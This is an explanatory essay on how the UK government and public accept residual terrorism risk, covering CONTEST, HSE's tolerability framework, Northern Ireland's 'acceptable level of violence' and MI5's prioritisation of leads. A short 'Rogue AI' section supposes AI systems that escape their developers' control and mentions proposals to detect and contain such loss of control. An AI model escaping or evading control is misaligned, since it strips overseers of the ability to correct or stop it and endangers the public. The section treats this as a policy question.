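# Public and political acceptance of residual terrorism risk

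## What does it mean for a government to accept some risk of terrorism?

Residual terrorism risk is the danger of attack that remains after a government has taken its chosen counter-terrorism measures. Every government lives with some of it, and a few, including the United Kingdom's, say so in public. The UK's counter-terrorism strategy, CONTEST, dates from 2003 and has four strands: Prevent (stopping people from becoming terrorists), Pursue (stopping attacks), Protect (strengthening defences) and Prepare (limiting the damage when an attack happens). Prepare would have little purpose if the other strands always worked. In the latest edition, the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism strategy (CONTEST) 2023* (2023), the government says it aims to reduce the risk but "cannot reduce this risk to zero".

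A government or a public can "accept" the risk of terrorism in several senses, which are easy to confuse. Voters may agree with a pollster that attacks are inevitable and still blame the minister when one happens. A minister who privately expects attacks may find it impossible to say so publicly.

### What remains after the measures

ProtectUK, the official British source of counter-terrorism advice for businesses and venues, defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment", where treatment means anything people do to change a risk. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) uses the same term for disasters. UNDRR's *Residual risk* adds that because some risk remains even when the measures work, a country has to maintain its emergency services and its capacity to recover.

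Some of the remaining risk is impossible to remove. In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), McCallum, the head of the domestic security service, said that people who radicalise themselves often tell nobody their plans and can move quickly, sometimes spontaneously, from intent to violence. Probably no budget would be large enough to catch all of them.

But another part of the risk remains because somebody decided not to remove it. In the same speech, McCallum spoke of choosing what to pursue among hundreds of fragmentary leads, while the same staff also have to deal with Russian, Chinese and Iranian activity. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises that reports on protective security against terrorism should recognise residual risk. Residual risk therefore depends partly on terrorists and partly on such choices,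 and the two can be very hard to tell apart after an attack.

A government facing a threat such as terrorism can try to eliminate it, or suppress it to a level that society can live with. The Thames Barrier is an example of suppression. No government can prevent extreme tides, and eliminating the risk they pose to central London would have meant moving the city. The Barrier makes a flood there much less likely, as long as somebody maintains the gates and closes them in time.

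A government that suppresses terrorism without eliminating it has to keep up the effort indefinitely. The Home Office says pressure from Britain and its allies has suppressed the most serious terrorist threats, but it also reports signs that al-Qaeda and Daesh (Islamic State) are resurging and expects both groups to take advantage wherever the pressure drops.

### Tolerable and acceptable risk

British regulators developed their vocabulary for discussing tolerable risk during a debate about nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of industrial safety, publish guidelines on the levels of risk it considered tolerable. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and again in 1992.

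Until then experts had mostly kept the subject to themselves. Some said openly that ordinary people only want to believe there is no risk, and that public discussion provokes objections to things that weren't bothering anyone. HSE replied that many people were bothered. It held that the people who have to bear a risk, not just experts, should make the final judgement on whether it is tolerable, and that they are entitled to the best technical advice.

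In HSE's usage, an acceptable risk is one that people are "prepared to take... pretty well as it is". The risk from lightning comes close to this. Lightning kills a few people, but apart from taking some simple precautions, nobody behaves differently because of it. A tolerable risk is one that people live with to secure a benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly. They do not regard it as negligible, and they expect the people in charge to keep it under review and reduce it further when they can.

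Regulators sort risks into three regions. They refuse a risk if it is too great or its outcome too bad, and ask for no further precaution if it is already small enough. Any risk between those limits must be made "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from the regulator HSE, explains this as weighing the risk against the trouble of controlling it. The comparison favours precaution, because the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where a major chemical accident could happen, adds that a risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it meets this test. Whether such a risk is tolerable therefore depends as much on how well it is managed as on its size, and even a small risk within that region fails if the operator could cheaply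 reduce it and has not.

The "reasonably practicable" test has since entered terrorism law. Under the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, known as Martyn's Law, those responsible for certain larger venues and events must consider how vulnerable these are to attack and, where appropriate, take "reasonably practicable steps" to reduce that vulnerability, according to the Home Office's statutory guidance.

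A government that accepts some risk of terrorism tolerates the chance that its security measures will fail, for the sake of some other benefit. It does not approve of terrorism, and its police and courts still pursue and imprison plotters. With nuclear power, the benefit is electricity, which comes from the same plant as the danger. Terrorism itself has no benefit to set against the harm, so the benefit has to come from not taking some security measures. Andrew Parker, then head of MI5, made this point in October 2017, a year in which Britain suffered five terrorist attacks. The Daily Hampshire Gazette (2017) reported him as saying that attacks will sometimes occur "because this is a free society", one that does not monitor everybody all the time, and that nobody would want to live in a country that did.

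Parker's argument fits HSE's definition well in that he describes a risk, a benefit and an agency working to control the risk. It fits less well with HSE's observations that people demand much lower levels of risk when others impose it on them than when they choose it, and that they object more to dangers they particularly dread. A terrorist attack is both involuntary and dreaded. Some members of society also carry more of the risk than others. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living near it while others further away share the benefits. The freedom from surveillance that Parker defended belongs to everyone in Britain, but the plots that police and MI5 stopped in the years before 2023 were aimed at public figures such as MPs, particular communities and Pride events, among other targets.

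### Three degrees of openness

A government that leaves some risk in place can be more or less frank about it. An official might say any of the following, each of which commits the government to more than the one above it:

- **Admission:** "We will not be able to stop every attack."
- **A limited aim:** "Our aim is to reduce the risk of terrorism, and we do not expect to end it."
- **A stated quantity:** "We judge that one deadly attack a year is a level this country should tolerate in return for its liberties."

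When a government admits that it cannot stop every terrorist attack, it is making a forecast, which is compatible with any aim, including zero attacks. McCallum said in 2022 that it "won't be possible to find and stop every single developing plot". In his October 2025 speech, which the Hull & Humber Chamber (2025) reprinted as *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, he called total security impossible in a free society and immediately added that MI5 strives for it "night and day".

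A limited aim changes what counts as success. CONTEST's aim is, roughly, to reduce the risk of terrorism so that people can live freely and with confidence. A strategy with that aim can be working even in a year when someone dies in an attack, whereas one that aims to prevent all attacks would have failed.

British officials have repeatedly acknowledged in print that some risk of terrorism will remain, and they have adopted a limited aim, but they have not stated how much risk they accept. CONTEST, the Home Office's strategy, reports nine declared terrorist attacks in the United Kingdom between its 2018 and 2023 editions, with six people killed, and 39 late-stage plots disrupted since March 2017. MI5 uses "late-stage" for plots that were close to being carried out. These figures are counts of past events, and the strategy sets no number of attacks or deaths that would be consistent with success.

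The British state does put numbers on the risk of death it will tolerate from industry, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets them out in a document written for the general public. The state seems reluctant to do this only for some kinds of harm, including terrorism, perhaps because of how the public would react. Forecasting an attack leaves the blame with the terrorists, but stating a tolerable level of risk would sound like allowing some deaths, and the family of the next person killed would learn that the death fell within that allowance.

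However, a government that aims to "reduce" the risk of terrorism without giving a number doesn't specify how much reduction would be enough. Ministers can then describe almost any level of remaining risk as consistent with their aim, and their critics can describe almost any attack as proof that the aim was missed.

### Three senses of public acceptance

The claim that the public accepts the risk has a similar problem. It could be based on what people tell pollsters, what they do after an attack, or the fact that they are not asking for more protection.

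Polls are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are perhaps also the easiest to misread. The Home Office says in CONTEST that most people feel safe from terrorism and trust the government to protect them from it. This does not show that people accept a residual risk. Someone may feel safe because she thinks MI5 will stop every plot, a belief that McCallum's admission contradicts.

Behaviour after an attack includes whether people keep travelling and going out, how they vote, and whether they still trust the police and the government. It is harder to fake than an opinion, but it also needs careful interpretation. A commuter who takes the train the next morning may be defiant or unworried, or may just have to get to work. Votes and trust reflect what people think of those in charge more than what they think of the risk. This matters a good deal under HSE's definition, in which tolerating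 a risk includes being confident that somebody is controlling it properly, because an attack can destroy that confidence without making another attack more likely.

When people do not demand more protection, the risk comes closest to what HSE calls acceptable, meaning that people will take it more or less as they find it. But people may be silent because they are content, because they have never thought about the matter, or because they have concluded that asking is useless. The experts who wanted to keep nuclear risk out of public discussion took silence as a sign that people preferred not to know, and HSE thought those experts were wrong.

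The same person can accept the risk of terrorism in one sense and reject it in another. She might tell a pollster in March that attacks are bound to happen, take her usual train the morning after a bombing in June, and sign a petition in July for scanners at every station. She could be sincere each time, so whether she "accepts" the risk depends on which of these one treats as evidence. A government that relied on her poll answer would be unprepared for her demand for scanners.

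### Rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of everyone else entitled to control it. It need not be malicious or do much damage.

*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines a "potentially rogue AI" more narrowly, as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. HSE's scheme has a region for outcomes so bad that a regulator must refuse the risk whatever its benefits, and Bengio's catastrophe is an obvious candidate for it. The wider definition also includes a system that escapes its controls, does limited harm and gets shut down, and one can at least ask whether a society would tolerate some of that.

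Governments would have to ask how much risk from rogue AI to accept only if they could reduce that risk but not easily eliminate it. If they could eliminate it easily, they would have no reason to accept any, and if they could not reduce it at all, they would have no level to choose. The question becomes difficult when developers and governments can catch most rogue systems, but catching the rest would mean giving up uses of AI that people value. A government in that position would be leaving some risk in place, as it does with terrorism, and would have to decide how much of this to say publicly.

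Proposals for dealing with the danger from AI already divide between trying to eliminate it and accepting that some will remain. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 described one of each. The nonprofit ControlAI is campaigning to ban the development of superintelligent AI, which is an attempt to eliminate the danger. The research organisation RAND has made recommendations for detecting, escalating and containing a loss of control, which assume that some systems will escape control. In an early admission that some risk remains, OpenAI told a committee of MPs in October 2026, on the subject of rogue AI, "I cannot assure the committee", according to Constantin (2026) in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*.

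## How did Britain come to live with a level of violence in Northern Ireland?

More than thirty years before CONTEST, a British minister told reporters that the government did not expect to eliminate the Irish Republican Army (IRA), a terrorist organisation in Northern Ireland. Most Protestants there were unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and most Catholics were nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. The IRA killed soldiers, police officers and civilians to force Britain out. Loyalist paramilitaries, on the unionist side, mainly killed Catholic civilians. The conflict, usually called the Troubles, began in 1969 and lasted about thirty years.

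At first Northern Ireland had its own parliament and government at Stormont, under unionist control. In August 1971 its prime minister, Brian Faulkner, introduced internment, the detention of suspects without trial, and the killing got worse. According to a press report of 26 August, reprinted in The Irish News (2021), 90 people had died since 1969, 30 of them in the two weeks or so since internment began.

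### Maudling's remark

Reginald Maudling, the Home Secretary, flew to Belfast in mid-December 1971, after an especially bad fortnight. CAIN, an online archive of the conflict at Ulster University, lists a loyalist bomb that killed fifteen Catholics in a bar on 4 December and an IRA bomb that killed four Protestants, two of them small children, in a furniture shop a week later. On 12 December republicans shot dead a unionist senator, the first politician to die in the conflict.

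Maudling met the Stormont cabinet in private on 14 December. *Note of a Meeting Between the Home Secretary and the Cabinet* (1971), the secret minutes held in the Public Record Office of Northern Ireland (PRONI), records that he told ministers to expect some setbacks and said that the Army could not solve the problem by itself. One minister warned him that people in Northern Ireland relied on television and newspapers, and largely missed the subtleties of what politicians said at Westminster.

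At a press conference the next day, Maudling said that one could not speak of eliminating the IRA completely. The security forces aimed instead to reduce its violence to "something like an acceptable level".

The admission was new. In October he had told MPs that the government's continuing policy was "to defeat terrorism", according to Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament. Sixteen days before the press conference, in a debate recorded in Hansard as *Northern Ireland*, he had asked them to support a policy of "putting an end to violence". The historian Charles Townshend later called the admission "wholly unprecedented in public rhetoric".

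Maudling probably meant the remark, though many people at the time took it for a gaffe. Simon Winchester, who was covering the visit for the Guardian, told BBC radio the same day that some Army officers had been saying the same thing the week before. In the transcript, PRONI's *William Hardcastle, World at One* (1971), Winchester also notes that Maudling would not specify what level he had in mind. CONTEST now does much the same, setting a limited aim without putting a number on it. The following year, 1972, was the worst of the conflict. Nearly 500 people died, which must have exceeded any level Maudling had in mind.

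He had also spoken only of the IRA's violence, although loyalists had carried out the deadliest attack that month. According to Winchester, he said at the same press conference that unarmed Protestant vigilantes were doing a good job. The Defence Secretary, Lord Carrington, had said a month earlier that they should not exist.

Ian Paisley, who had just founded the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), replied in the Stormont parliament that no level of violence was acceptable. This was an easy reply to make because people in Belfast were not going to accept the bombing of a furniture shop. Maudling was describing something closer to what HSE later called a tolerable risk than an acceptable one. But using the word "tolerable" might not have spared him criticism after so many funerals that week.

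Nationalist parties were already boycotting Maudling when he made the remark, although some later accounts say they did so because of it. The Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), the main nationalist party, was staying away from Stormont in protest against internment, and Maudling complained in a radio interview on the day of the press conference that the party would not meet him. CAIN records an estimate that 16,000 households were withholding rent and rates that October over internment. Many Catholics were angrier about what the government was doing to stop the violence than about its admission that some violence would continue.

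Edward Heath, the prime minister, visited Northern Ireland on 23 December, eight days after the press conference, and said he was determined to end the violence. This was a return to the government's earlier language, which Maudling did not fully adopt. Six weeks after the press conference, an MP asked him about a report that he saw little likelihood of a final military solution. In his reply, recorded in Hansard, Maudling neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said that there had to be "a twin solution, military and political".

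### Holding the violence down

The British government suspended the Stormont parliament in March 1972 and began governing Northern Ireland directly. Ministers avoided the word "acceptable" from then on but kept much of the idea. In July 1976 Merlyn Rees, the Northern Ireland Secretary, told MPs that the most important security need was to help reduce "the level of violence", and that ordinary citizens would judge the whole policy by this. A ministerial committee he chaired had found no way of "ridding the Province of violence overnight", and he expected the effort to take a long time (Hansard, 1976).

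Rees planned to put the police in charge. In January he had described the aim as "achieving the primacy of the police", a phrase that also appears in Hansard (1976). Detectives would gather evidence and bring suspects before the courts, as with any other crime, and the Army would stay on in support. Rees argued that any other way of imposing order would alienate one community or the other. He wanted to set up new regional crime squads and expand the police force, the Royal Ulster Constabulary, which then had 5,050 of a planned 6,500 regular officers. The Ulster Defence Regiment, a locally recruited part of the Army, would take over duties such as permanent vehicle checkpoints. Airey Neave, for the Conservative opposition, supported the emergency powers but asked whether this was still "a containing operation" or whether the security forces would go on the offensive.

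Relying on local forces also meant that they suffered a larger share of the security forces' deaths. Of the 20 members of the security forces who had died by late August 1971, 14 were regular soldiers, most of them from outside Northern Ireland. In the first half of 1976, the regular Army lost six men, while the RUC and the UDR lost 22 between them. That shift was under way before Rees announced his plan, which was bound to reinforce it. Deaths among local police officers probably put less pressure on a government in London than deaths among soldiers from English and Scottish towns.

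The government also wanted ordinary life to go on for most people. In June 1978 it told MPs that the centres of Cookstown, Bangor and Londonderry had reopened to traffic after being closed off by barriers. According to the same speech, in Hansard (1978), there were 175 deaths in the first six months of 1976. Terrorism killed 88 people in the United Kingdom in all of 1978.

Figures like these led some officials to think they would win after all. Under Roy Mason, who succeeded Rees in September 1976, the security establishment "seemed convinced that the war was almost won", according to an account in the CAIN archive. So the government did not simply settle on a tolerable number of deaths in 1971 and stick to it. Army intelligence was more pessimistic. In a secret assessment that leaked to republicans, Brigadier James Glover predicted that the IRA would be able to return intermittently to at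 least the violence of early 1978 for the foreseeable future. His view proved more accurate, since the conflict went on for another twenty years.

The police counted 3,296 deaths from the violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1999, according to *See No Evil, Hear No Evil* (2002), Colin Knox's study of paramilitary violence. Rory Butcher's *An Acceptable Level of Violence* puts the toll by the end of the 1970s at 2,000. Estimates differ slightly, but together these figures imply about 200 deaths a year in the 1970s and about 65 a year over the next two decades, in a population of about 1.5 million. At the later rate per person, terrorism would kill about 3,000 people a year in today's United Kingdom. It killed six in the roughly five years between the last two editions of CONTEST.

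Butcher thinks the attempt to restore normal life failed, and may even have entrenched violence in people's lives. The claim about entrenchment seems too strong for the late 1970s, when deaths were falling. But he is right that shoppers could drive into Bangor again while the IRA could still kill, as it did when it assassinated Lord Mountbatten in 1979.

### What governments overlooked after 1998

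The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998, also called the Belfast Agreement, set up a government in which unionists and nationalists would share power. Most of the main paramilitary groups were on ceasefire. That August a republican splinter group, the Real IRA, killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh, the worst single attack of the conflict in Northern Ireland. Knox reports, however, that in 1999 seven civilians were murdered and, for the first time since the Troubles began, no members of the security forces were killed.

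Paramilitaries continued to beat and shoot people in the areas they controlled, usually as punishment for car theft, burglary or drug dealing, or for crossing the paramilitaries. Police recorded 206 of these "punishment" attacks in 1999, the first full year after the agreement. One pressure group thought official figures missed 30 to 50 per cent of cases, partly because victims were afraid to go to the police. Sometimes the attackers got the wrong person. Knox describes republicans who went to the wrong flat and shot a 79-year-old man in both knees and both ankles.

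The government had to decide whether these attacks broke the paramilitaries' ceasefires. The agreement provided for the early release of prisoners whose organisations kept to their ceasefires, and Conservative MPs argued that organisations still breaking people's legs were not doing so. Mo Mowlam, the Northern Ireland Secretary, insisted on judging the ceasefires "in the round" and concluded that they were intact. If she had ruled otherwise, she might have had to stop the releases, and the agreement could have collapsed. She called the peace "imperfect, but better than none" in August 1999, when she ruled on a murder and an arms-smuggling operation that involved the IRA.

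Knox argues that a government sets an acceptable level of violence in practice by what it chooses to ignore, whatever it says in public. Ministers let paramilitaries punish people in their own areas with little fear of prosecution, and so had in effect decided that beatings were acceptable and bombings were not. The paramilitaries seem to have understood this. After the 1994 ceasefires, shootings fell and beatings rose, which Knox attributes to the paramilitaries' wish not to implicate the political parties linked to them. Some attackers phoned for an ambulance in advance and waited for the siren before they fired, because a death would have caused trouble for those parties.

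Mowlam argued in her defence that a working agreement offered the best chance of ending the attacks, since it would give communities the confidence to stand up to the people carrying them out. Knox accepts that the political gains were real, but not that any government should tolerate mutilation to secure them.

Killings also continued, at a much lower rate. In the Irish Times in 2018, the researcher Paul Nolan counted 158 since the agreement, about eight a year. He wrote that nobody wanted to use Maudling's phrase, but that most of those killed had died in deprived neighbourhoods the rest of society rarely saw, and that only a few cases attracted much attention. *Outside the system*, a 2023 opinion article in Byline Times, complained that people in Northern Ireland still walked under illegal paramilitary flags and that the paramilitaries' presence had become normal.

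One senior figure, Hugh Orde, did use the phrase in a 2010 speech at Oxford about dissident republicans, the groups that reject the peace settlement. He had recently stepped down as chief constable of the Police Service of Northern Ireland, the successor to the RUC. Orde doubted that the dissidents would respond to negotiation, and suggested that Northern Ireland might be at an "acceptable level of violence", though a far lower one than in Maudling's day. Jimmy Spratt, a DUP member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, called this outrageous and an insult to the people dissidents had killed. The Belfast Telegraph said that it gave comfort to terrorists. Violence had fallen enormously since 1971, as Orde had been careful to say, but the phrase was no easier to use, and perhaps even harder, because people had come to expect peace. Anthony McIntyre wrote in the same newspaper in 2018 that the violence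 of that year would once have satisfied many British politicians, but that the threshold for what was acceptable had moved.

### Accepted or endured?

Townshend described the idea of an acceptable level of violence as "half accepted, half rejected". He thought that a government that cannot eliminate terrorism must tolerate some, and that people can tolerate it too. Northern Ireland supports his view in that the state survived and most people went to work and brought up families through thirty years of violence, though it is less clear whether they had agreed to live with it.

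Voters in England, Scotland and Wales perhaps came closest to accepting the violence. They could have voted for parties that promised to withdraw or do whatever it took to win the conflict, and mostly did not. But they faced little of the danger, and people in the worst-affected parts of Belfast and Derry had much less say. Many Catholics had no confidence in a police force that was 88 per cent Protestant, and without such confidence a risk is not tolerable in HSE's sense.

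Fear does not explain everything. Rees told MPs in 1976 that he was worried by "the tacit acceptance of violence in some areas" (Hansard, 1976). More than twenty years later, a participant in one of Knox's focus groups in a republican part of Belfast described mothers running out to look for their children when they heard a stolen car. They wanted somebody to deal with the driver at once, and because the police did not come, they turned to the IRA. In a loyalist area, another participant wanted the police to take over and said that the paramilitaries had no place in Northern Ireland. Knox concludes that the communities supported the punishment attacks or at least acquiesced in them, but people may acquiesce because they have no one else to call.

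There is a similar disagreement about what brought the violence down. The Ministry of Defence's *Operation Banner* (2006) is the Army's review of its own part. The Irish Times' *British army paper illustrates respect for IRA* quotes the review's conclusion that the Army "did not 'win' in any recognisable way" but had cut violence to a level "which the population could live with". The officers believed this allowed a political process to begin. History Ireland's *Frank Kitson in Northern Ireland and the ‘British way’ of counterinsurgency* calls it "delusional" to describe a thirty-year war that ended in stalemate and compromise as a success. A harsher criticism is that the Army, by keeping the violence at a level that people in Great Britain could bear, relieved London of the need to find a settlement and so helped prolong the war.

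The death figures give some support to both sides. The first large fall came in 1973, when about 250 people died, roughly half as many as the year before, and a second came in 1977. Both came long before any lasting settlement, and the security forces probably deserve part of the credit. After 1977 the toll stayed at dozens of deaths a year for most of two decades, and it dropped to single figures only after the ceasefires and the Good Friday Agreement. Suppression seems to have been able to reduce the violence only so far. The government did try for a settlement early on, which counts against the charge that suppression made London complacent. It set up a power-sharing executive under the Sunningdale Agreement of December 1973, but a strike by unionist workers brought the executive down the following May.

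The punishment attacks also rose and fell with political events to some extent. When the new power-sharing government first sat, from December 1999 to February 2000, reported attacks in republican areas almost stopped. After London suspended it, the IRA reportedly ordered its members to resume the attacks. Loyalist attacks had continued throughout.

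## What does CONTEST promise, and who decides which risks are left?

After Maudling, British ministers avoided naming an acceptable level of violence. CONTEST avoids naming one by defining its aim in terms of ordinary life. The 2023 edition aims to reduce the risk from terrorism so that people can "go about their lives freely and with confidence".

That wording has barely changed, and Labour, coalition and Conservative ministers all kept the verb "reduce". The government kept the first version, from 2003, secret and published later ones in 2006, 2009, 2011, 2018 and 2023. In 2006 and 2009 the aim covered only international terrorism, which then mainly meant al-Qaeda. The coalition government dropped the word "international" in 2011, when it widened the strategy to other kinds of terrorism, and a Conservative government added the protection of British citizens overseas to the aim in 2018.

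In September 2025 an MP asked about a "proposed review of Contest". In *Counter-terrorism*, the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis (2025), replied only that the government kept the strategy's delivery under constant review and would consider new guidance when it published "future iterations". Four months later, in another written answer, *Radicalism*, Jarvis (2026) still described the July 2023 edition as the most recent.

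### Why normal life became the measure

David Omand, a former head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, oversaw the first version of CONTEST as security and intelligence coordinator in the Cabinet Office. In his book *Securing the State* (2010), he explained that terrorists want to disrupt normal life, so a government that keeps it going denies them much of what they want, even if it cannot stop every bomb. Omand took "freely" to mean without giving up civil liberties or the rule of law, and "with confidence" to mean that people would still use trains and planes, and that visitors and investors would still come.

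He also divided the risk into three parts that a government could work on separately: how likely an attack is, how vulnerable its target is, and how much damage and disruption follow. Pursue and Prevent reduce the likelihood, Protect reduces the vulnerability, and Prepare reduces the damage. If the risk is the product of these parts, halving each one cuts the risk to an eighth, but repeated halving never reduces it to zero.

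Some evidence supports Omand's emphasis on confidence. The Home Office cites an estimate that the five attacks of 2017 directly cost up to £172 million. RAND Europe estimated that they may have indirectly reduced that year's GDP by up to £3.4 billion, about twenty times as much. Both figures are upper estimates, but they suggest that the reaction to an attack can cost the economy far more than the attack itself.

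Confidence is an awkward measure of success, though, because people can feel safe without knowing the risk, and a government that wants them to feel confident has a reason to say little about what it cannot stop. Average confidence can also hide differences between groups. In spring 2026, most people in Britain could go about their lives as usual, but many Jewish families saw guards in an ordinary week. According to the UK government's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026), funding to protect Jewish communities reached £58 million that year, the most any British government had spent on this, and paid for police patrols and for security at synagogues, schools and community centres.

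### The aim and the foreword

The 2023 edition also contains much bolder language, as did the 2018 edition, which included a promise that terrorists would have no safe spaces online. In her 2023 foreword, Suella Braverman, then Home Secretary, wrote that through CONTEST "we ensure terrorists do not succeed", and ended with "We will not flinch." A few pages later, officials wrote that Britain and its allies must "ruthlessly prioritise finite resources" and that balancing terrorism against other threats would remain a constant challenge.

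These passages are compatible if "succeed" has the meaning Omand might have given it, where terrorists fail whenever ordinary life goes on. Someone who has just heard about a stabbing would probably take the word more simply and say the attacker succeeded.

Few members of the public are likely to have read the whole document, so what they hear about the strategy depends largely on what ministers repeat. In May 2026, Jarvis told MPs in *National security developments and the national threat level* that CONTEST "aims to ensure people can go about their lives freely and with confidence". He left out the part about reducing the risk, probably to be brief, but the omission makes a limited aim sound like a guarantee.

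Those who asked questions afterwards also assumed something like a guarantee. Parallel Parliament's *National Security Debate* (2026) records the Liberal Democrat MP Christine Jardine asking how soon new laws could arrive "to reassure the public that everything is being done". A government that ruthlessly prioritises its resources is not doing everything. Jarvis did not address this, and told her he was trying to fast-track the legislation.

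### How MI5 and the police choose whom to watch

The Home Secretary leads on CONTEST, and ministers set the budgets. Within those budgets, MI5 officers and detectives make most of the decisions about whom to investigate. The outline of how they decide is public, largely because of reviews that followed attacks, including one by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee in 2014 and one by the lawyer David Anderson in 2017.

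Leads come from informants, intercepted messages, foreign agencies and members of the public. Many are fragments, such as a nickname or an anonymous threat online. MI5 and counter-terrorism police jointly assess how serious the danger would be if the information were true, how credible the information is, and whether they could respond proportionately. If a lead fails these tests, they may drop it or pass it to another body, such as a local police force.

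If a lead passes, MI5 opens an investigation and gives it a priority. In the scheme the committee described in 2014, there were four bands:

- **Priority 1:** somebody is planning an attack.
- **Priority 2:** people are involved in other serious extremist activity, such as terrorist training or large-scale fundraising.
- **Priority 3:** MI5 has uncorroborated information that it needs to check.
- **Priority 4:** somebody who was once a serious threat might become one again.

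Officers also rank the people within an investigation, since a plot's organiser needs more attention than his flatmate. They revise these rankings constantly. When a surveillance team joins an urgent case, it has usually left a less urgent one, and the people it was following may go unwatched for a while.

A "subject of interest" is a person whom MI5 or the police are investigating, or have investigated, for possible links to terrorism. In 2018 the government said that about 3,000 were under active investigation, in more than 500 operations, and that the cases of about 20,000 others had been closed. Most of the 3,000 were not under close surveillance. Parker, the former MI5 chief, had explained in 2013 that being known to the agency did not mean being closely watched.

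MI5 closes a case when its officers judge that the person is not, or is no longer, a threat to national security. It keeps the records and checks some of them for signs that a person has become active again, but nobody generally follows these people. The Westminster and Manchester attackers of 2017 were both closed subjects of interest, while one of the London Bridge attackers was under active investigation at the time.

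It is still hard to see how MI5 could watch everyone it has ever investigated. There were nine attacks in about five years before the 2023 edition. Even if a different closed subject had carried out each one, MI5 would have had to watch more than 2,000 people for every attacker, most of them for no good reason. It would also have missed any attacker it had never heard of.

More recent official statements are vaguer about numbers. Jarvis told MPs in May 2026 that investigative casework on terrorist plots, espionage and threats from states had reached record levels, but he did not say how many people this involved.

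The cases have probably become harder to rank as well. In the 2023 edition, the Home Office says that individuals or small groups acting without direction from a terrorist organisation had carried out every attack in the UK for more than a decade. A plotter in a network has contacts, who may already be under investigation, whereas a teenager acting alone may have none. The Home Office adds that such people often give some sign of what they intend, online or in person. So at least part of this risk comes from signs going unreported or officers ranking them too low.

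Even unlikely suspects can matter. Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* quotes McCallum on an MI5 investigation into a 13-year-old with extreme right-wing views. Information from the investigation helped another country prevent a lethal attack.

### Plots stopped and attacks suffered

The best-known measure of how well this works is the number of late-stage plots that MI5 and the police have stopped. In October 2024, McCallum put it at 43 since March 2017. Counter Terror Business' *MI5 director general gives annual threat update* reports that a year later he put it at 19, but counted from the start of 2020.

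| Published | Counting from | Late-stage plots stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | March 2017 | 39 | Home Office |
| October 2024 | March 2017 | 43 | McCallum's annual speech |
| October 2025 | Start of 2020 | 19 | Counter Terror Business |
| May 2026 | 2020 | 19 | Jarvis |

Together these figures imply that at least 24 of the 43 plots date from before 2020. That is more than eight a year, compared with about three a year from 2020 to October 2025. The rate may have fallen because fewer people were planning attacks, or because the police were arresting them earlier, before their plots reached a late stage. The police may also have been missing more plots. The May 2026 figure is the same as the one from seven months earlier, so Jarvis may have been repeating it.

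Comparing stopped plots with successful attacks is even harder, and the Home Office got it wrong. Braverman's foreword originally combined nine attacks and 39 plots into an average of "almost eight attempted attacks per year" since 2018, but it counted the plots from March 2017 and the attacks only from the 2018 edition. The Home Office corrected the passage two months after publication and removed the average.

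Counting both attacks and stopped plots from March 2017 adds that year's five attacks, for a total of at least 14 attacks and 39 stopped plots. So about a quarter of the known attempts that got close to an attack succeeded. This figure is rough because it leaves out people whom the police arrested or Prevent diverted earlier, and it counts a man who picks up a kitchen knife on impulse the same as a group with a bomb.

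### Terrorism against other threats

MI5 also has to rank terrorism against its other work. In October 2024 McCallum said that growing threats from other states had forced it to "pare back" its counter-terrorism effort. The Jersey Evening Post's *MI5 ‘alive’ to risk Middle East tensions pose to terror threat* reports that in the same speech he spoke of a "worsening threat from al Qaida and in particular from Islamic State", which had resumed its efforts to export terrorism.

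MI5 was therefore reducing its work on a threat that McCallum, its head, believed was getting worse. A security service is unlikely to give a much clearer public example of knowingly accepting a risk. McCallum had presumably concluded that neglecting Russian sabotage and Iranian assassination plots would be more dangerous, though he did not call the remaining terrorism risk satisfactory.

The Home Office had described a similar shift more positively in 2023, saying that success in suppressing the worst threats had "enabled a rebalancing" of resources towards other dangers. But in the same summary, it judged that the risk from terrorism was rising again. When the threat is growing, moving staff away from it looks less like a benefit of success and much more like McCallum's sacrifice.

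MI5's work has continued to shift towards state threats. In October 2026 McCallum said that its work on terrorism and its work on state threats were "pretty much of equal scale", according to Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). Its state-threat caseload had quadrupled in ten years. Ministers have provided more money, which should ease the choice. Jarvis told MPs that the government had given counter-terrorism policing an extra £140 million the previous year and the intelligence services nearly £600 million. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of the gap this fills, because MI5 does not publish the number of terrorism leads it leaves alone.

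Ministers set the budget, the head of MI5 divides his share among different threats, and investigators decide which suspects to follow each week, so nobody chooses the total amount of residual risk. Most MPs probably learned about the paring back as the public did, from a speech made after it had happened.

### What the threat level tells people

Far more people have probably come across the national threat level than CONTEST itself. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), a team of analysts based at MI5, sets the level independently of ministers. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) lists five levels: "low" means JTAC thinks an attack is highly unlikely, "moderate" that one is possible but unlikely, "substantial" that one is likely, "severe" that one is highly likely, and "critical" that one is highly likely and may come soon.

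The government began publishing threat levels in 2006, and the national level has never since been below "substantial", which means that an attack is likely. By keeping the level permanently on its websites, the government acknowledges that some risk remains, but the levels don't indicate how much risk would be tolerable.

JTAC raised the threat level from "substantial" to "severe" on 30 April 2026. The day before, an attacker had stabbed and seriously injured two Jewish people in Golders Green, north London. The UK government said the increase also reflected a threat from Islamists and the extreme right that had been growing for some time. The level does not rise automatically after an attack, because JTAC bases it on what it expects to happen next. It had stayed at "substantial" after an attack on a Manchester synagogue the previous October.

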